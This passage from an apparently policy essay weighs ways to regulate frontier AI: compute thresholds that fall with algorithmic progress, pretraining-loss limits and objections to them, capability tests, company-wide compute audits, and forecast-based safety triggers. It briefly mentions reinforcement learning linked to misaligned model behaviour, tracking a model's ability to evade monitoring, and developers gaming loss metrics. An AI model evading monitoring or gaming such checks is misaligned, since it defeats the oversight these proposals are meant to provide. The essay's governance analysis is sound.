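A regulator who reviews the threshold every year needs only a rough estimate of g, because the three columns differ by about a factor of three after one year, compared with more than 100 after four. A tenfold yearly gain is less extreme than it looks. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled from today's fastest estimate, two years would bring as much progress as four do at that estimate, and the threshold for a two-year review would fall to 7.7 × 10^21.

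D is the least known of these inputs. The slowest and fastest estimates of g differ by only a factor of ten over two years, but nobody can say within a factor of ten how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous capability that no model has yet shown. An error in D also produces an equal error in X, much as the choice of starting point accounted for most of the difference between the two key-length forecasts.

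Once a model shows the capability, its training compute puts an upper limit on D, just as the best known attack puts an upper limit on a cipher's strength. D could be much lower, because the developer was probably not trying to reach that capability with as little compute as possible. The limit is useful only if the regulator knows how much compute the model used.

J is nearly as uncertain. The fastest measured rates already include past jumps, so multiplying by J partly counts the same progress twice and makes the threshold somewhat stricter than necessary. But J = 10 covers only 3.3 bits. That is enough for Brunborg's speedrun record or one good technique applied after training, but not for a jump as large as the sudden breaks in cryptography.

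The result also needs an expiry date. None of the legal thresholds in force has one, so a figure that was right when lawmakers chose it stays in place until somebody changes it. A law could make the figure fall by a factor of g each year unless the regulator decided otherwise. A late review would then burden some harmless models, whereas with a fixed figure it lets dangerous ones through.

### The cost of a low threshold

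Blaze and colleagues could recommend a generous margin because encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. For training compute, a wider margin means a lower threshold, and each halving of the threshold brings more developers under the rule.

A threshold of 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP is 36 times lower than the EU's and 360 times lower than California's. It would have covered Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that runs on a laptop. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, a run at this threshold costs about $280,000, which a university group or a small start-up can afford. Kumar and Manning expected more than 100 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Far more would exceed this lower one, and almost all of them would be harmless.

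The burden would fall mostly on small developers. If testing a model and reporting the results costs $200,000, that adds 0.2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but about 70 percent to the cost of a $280,000 one. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring only a short automated test at the lower threshold and reserving the expensive tests for models that do well on it. It could also exempt companies with little revenue, as California does for its heavier duties, but then nobody would examine a dangerous model from a small developer.

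More frequent reviews are probably the cheapest remedy. With a sixfold yearly gain, reviewing the threshold every year instead of every two years allows it to be six times higher without letting through models that are any more dangerous. A review needs a few analysts and good data from the companies, whereas a low threshold imposes costs on every developer whose models exceed it.

### Limits on pretraining loss

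A compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve because compute measures what goes into a model. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers also use pretraining loss, which measures the result of pretraining. A developer who finds a more efficient method reaches a loss limit with less compute, so that limit needs no correction for g, at least for gains in pretraining.

In the proposal, as Davidmanheim quotes it, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity, the unit OpenAI uses for loss, falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

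Regulators who set a limit on loss still can't be sure when developers will reach it. Reducing loss by 0.2 from GPT-4o's level of about 0.90 would take nine years at OpenAI's rate of progress before 2026, but 15 months at its rate since February. This uncertainty affects only the timing, whereas a compute threshold can become unsafe if regulators misjudge the rate of progress, even if every developer obeys it.

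Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The most damaging is that loss can't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
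|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This is a serious problem for a safety limit, which has to rule out excessive capabilities in the models it permits.

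The second objection is that developers could cheat. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new training objective was a way around the rule or simply a better method.

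Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would also apply to Kaplan's employer, a competitor, but the figures in the table are hard to dispute.

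Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep improving their methods under the limit without using them in a large training run. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a developer that broke the agreement after a two-year freeze could train with methods 36 times as efficient as those it used for its last model. The unused methods could also leak to someone who had never signed the agreement. Limits on compute have the same problem, which is why the MIRI draft treaty also restricts research.

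They still favor the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare and the first version of a standard can be improved. But they think further training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, even a loss limit that holds perfectly might not prevent what it was meant to prevent.

### Testing models and auditing companies

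Capability tests don't require an estimate of D, because testers look for the dangerous capability itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one of the more realistic kinds, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success rates shows how much the model helps.

The companies' safety frameworks depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, warned that tests were not on track to play the role people expected. Because models now pass so many existing tests, the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring them on unsolved problems. Such problems are hard to exhaust, but a model's failure on an open problem in mathematics is little evidence of whether it could help a terrorist.

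Tests also come too late to prevent a model from being trained, so they work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. According to Faisal, Kaplan's own proposal would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

A regulator can also apply rules to a whole company, so that the company can't avoid them by splitting up a training run or keeping a model below a threshold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which each company would log everything its chips do, classify the work and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check it. In the paper's example, a company reduces the share of its computing used to make models more capable from about two-thirds to a fifth, and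 uses much of the rest to serve customers.

This covers reinforcement learning, distillation and small experiments, which a threshold for single training runs tends to miss. It also doesn't require an estimate of D. Its main weakness is that research is hard to classify, because much of it improves both safety and capability. A company could also do some of its work on chips it doesn't report. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat.

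A limit set as a share of computing also decays. If the company's total computing grew fourfold a year, research restricted to a fifth of its chips would regain its earlier amount of computing in about ten months. Better algorithms would also make each chip more productive in the meantime. The permitted share would therefore have to keep falling, or the rule would have to limit the company's total computing.

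Company rules also don't help with developers they don't cover. They suit a time when only a few companies can build dangerous models, and they should take effect before that changes. A low compute threshold is more useful later, when a developer the regulator has never heard of could build the next dangerous model.

### Acting on a forecast

Nobody is known to have a quantum computer that can break RSA. Officials set the federal deadline of 2030 in anticipation of one, because replacing the old systems takes years and an attacker would be unlikely to announce a success. In November 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its own research.

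*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing to trace the company's decision that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI research that speeds up AI progress. One way to meet the threshold is for one year to bring as much progress as two years would have brought before, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold.

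These statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company observes or expects. Waiting to observe one would probably mean acting late, because benchmark scores show how fast research was moving when researchers developed the tested models, which may have been many months earlier. On November 2, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously recognized such an acceleration only after it occurred.

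The measurements were also too close to the threshold to settle the question. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The outcome of a rule that required proof of a factor of 2 would therefore have depended mostly on measurement error.

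A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic had its forecasts for future models removed from METR's public assessment, and that Anthropic's announcement doesn't say which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company could withhold its forecasts or keep them vague to put off an inconvenient conclusion. It would be easier to trust if it gave its forecasts to an auditor in advance and published them once they no longer helped competitors, so that people could compare them with what happened.

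Reaching the threshold also needs to trigger a specific action. Federal agencies must have replaced their old encryption by 2030, whereas Anthropic said after its determination that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy lists plans for that stage, including close recording of important AI development work and more security research, but presents the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Faisal reports that in late November the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a more specific rule, under which companies would wait a fixed number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research.

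Regulators could use forecasts to correct a compute threshold between reviews. If a regulator had assumed a sixfold yearly gain and the companies' own data pointed to a tenfold one, it could immediately lower the threshold from 2.8 × 10^23 to 10^23 FLOP. It would need those data, which Anthropic and OpenAI have only recently begun to share.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Reviews work in cryptography because people can replace a weak system. They also work fairly well for closed models, since the developer can restrict or withdraw a model if a regulator lowers the threshold. Published weights can't be withdrawn. They are like an encrypted message that an attacker has already recorded, which is still protected only by its old key even if new messages use longer ones.

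The allowance J has to be larger when a developer plans to publish the weights. Later advances in pretraining don't change a finished model, but users can go on improving it in other ways for years after the review. Two improvements each worth a fivefold increase in training compute are together worth a 25-fold increase, which is more than J = 10 allows.

With J = 100 the threshold for a two-year review falls to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is only slightly more than O'Brien and colleagues would have needed to train their 6.9-billion-parameter research model from scratch, so nearly every useful open-weight model would be above the threshold, and it would hardly distinguish between them. The decision to publish then has to depend on tests in which the testers try much harder than usual to make the model dangerous. A developer can also offer the model on its own servers for some months first, so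 that outsiders have time to find what the testers missed while the developer can still withdraw the model.
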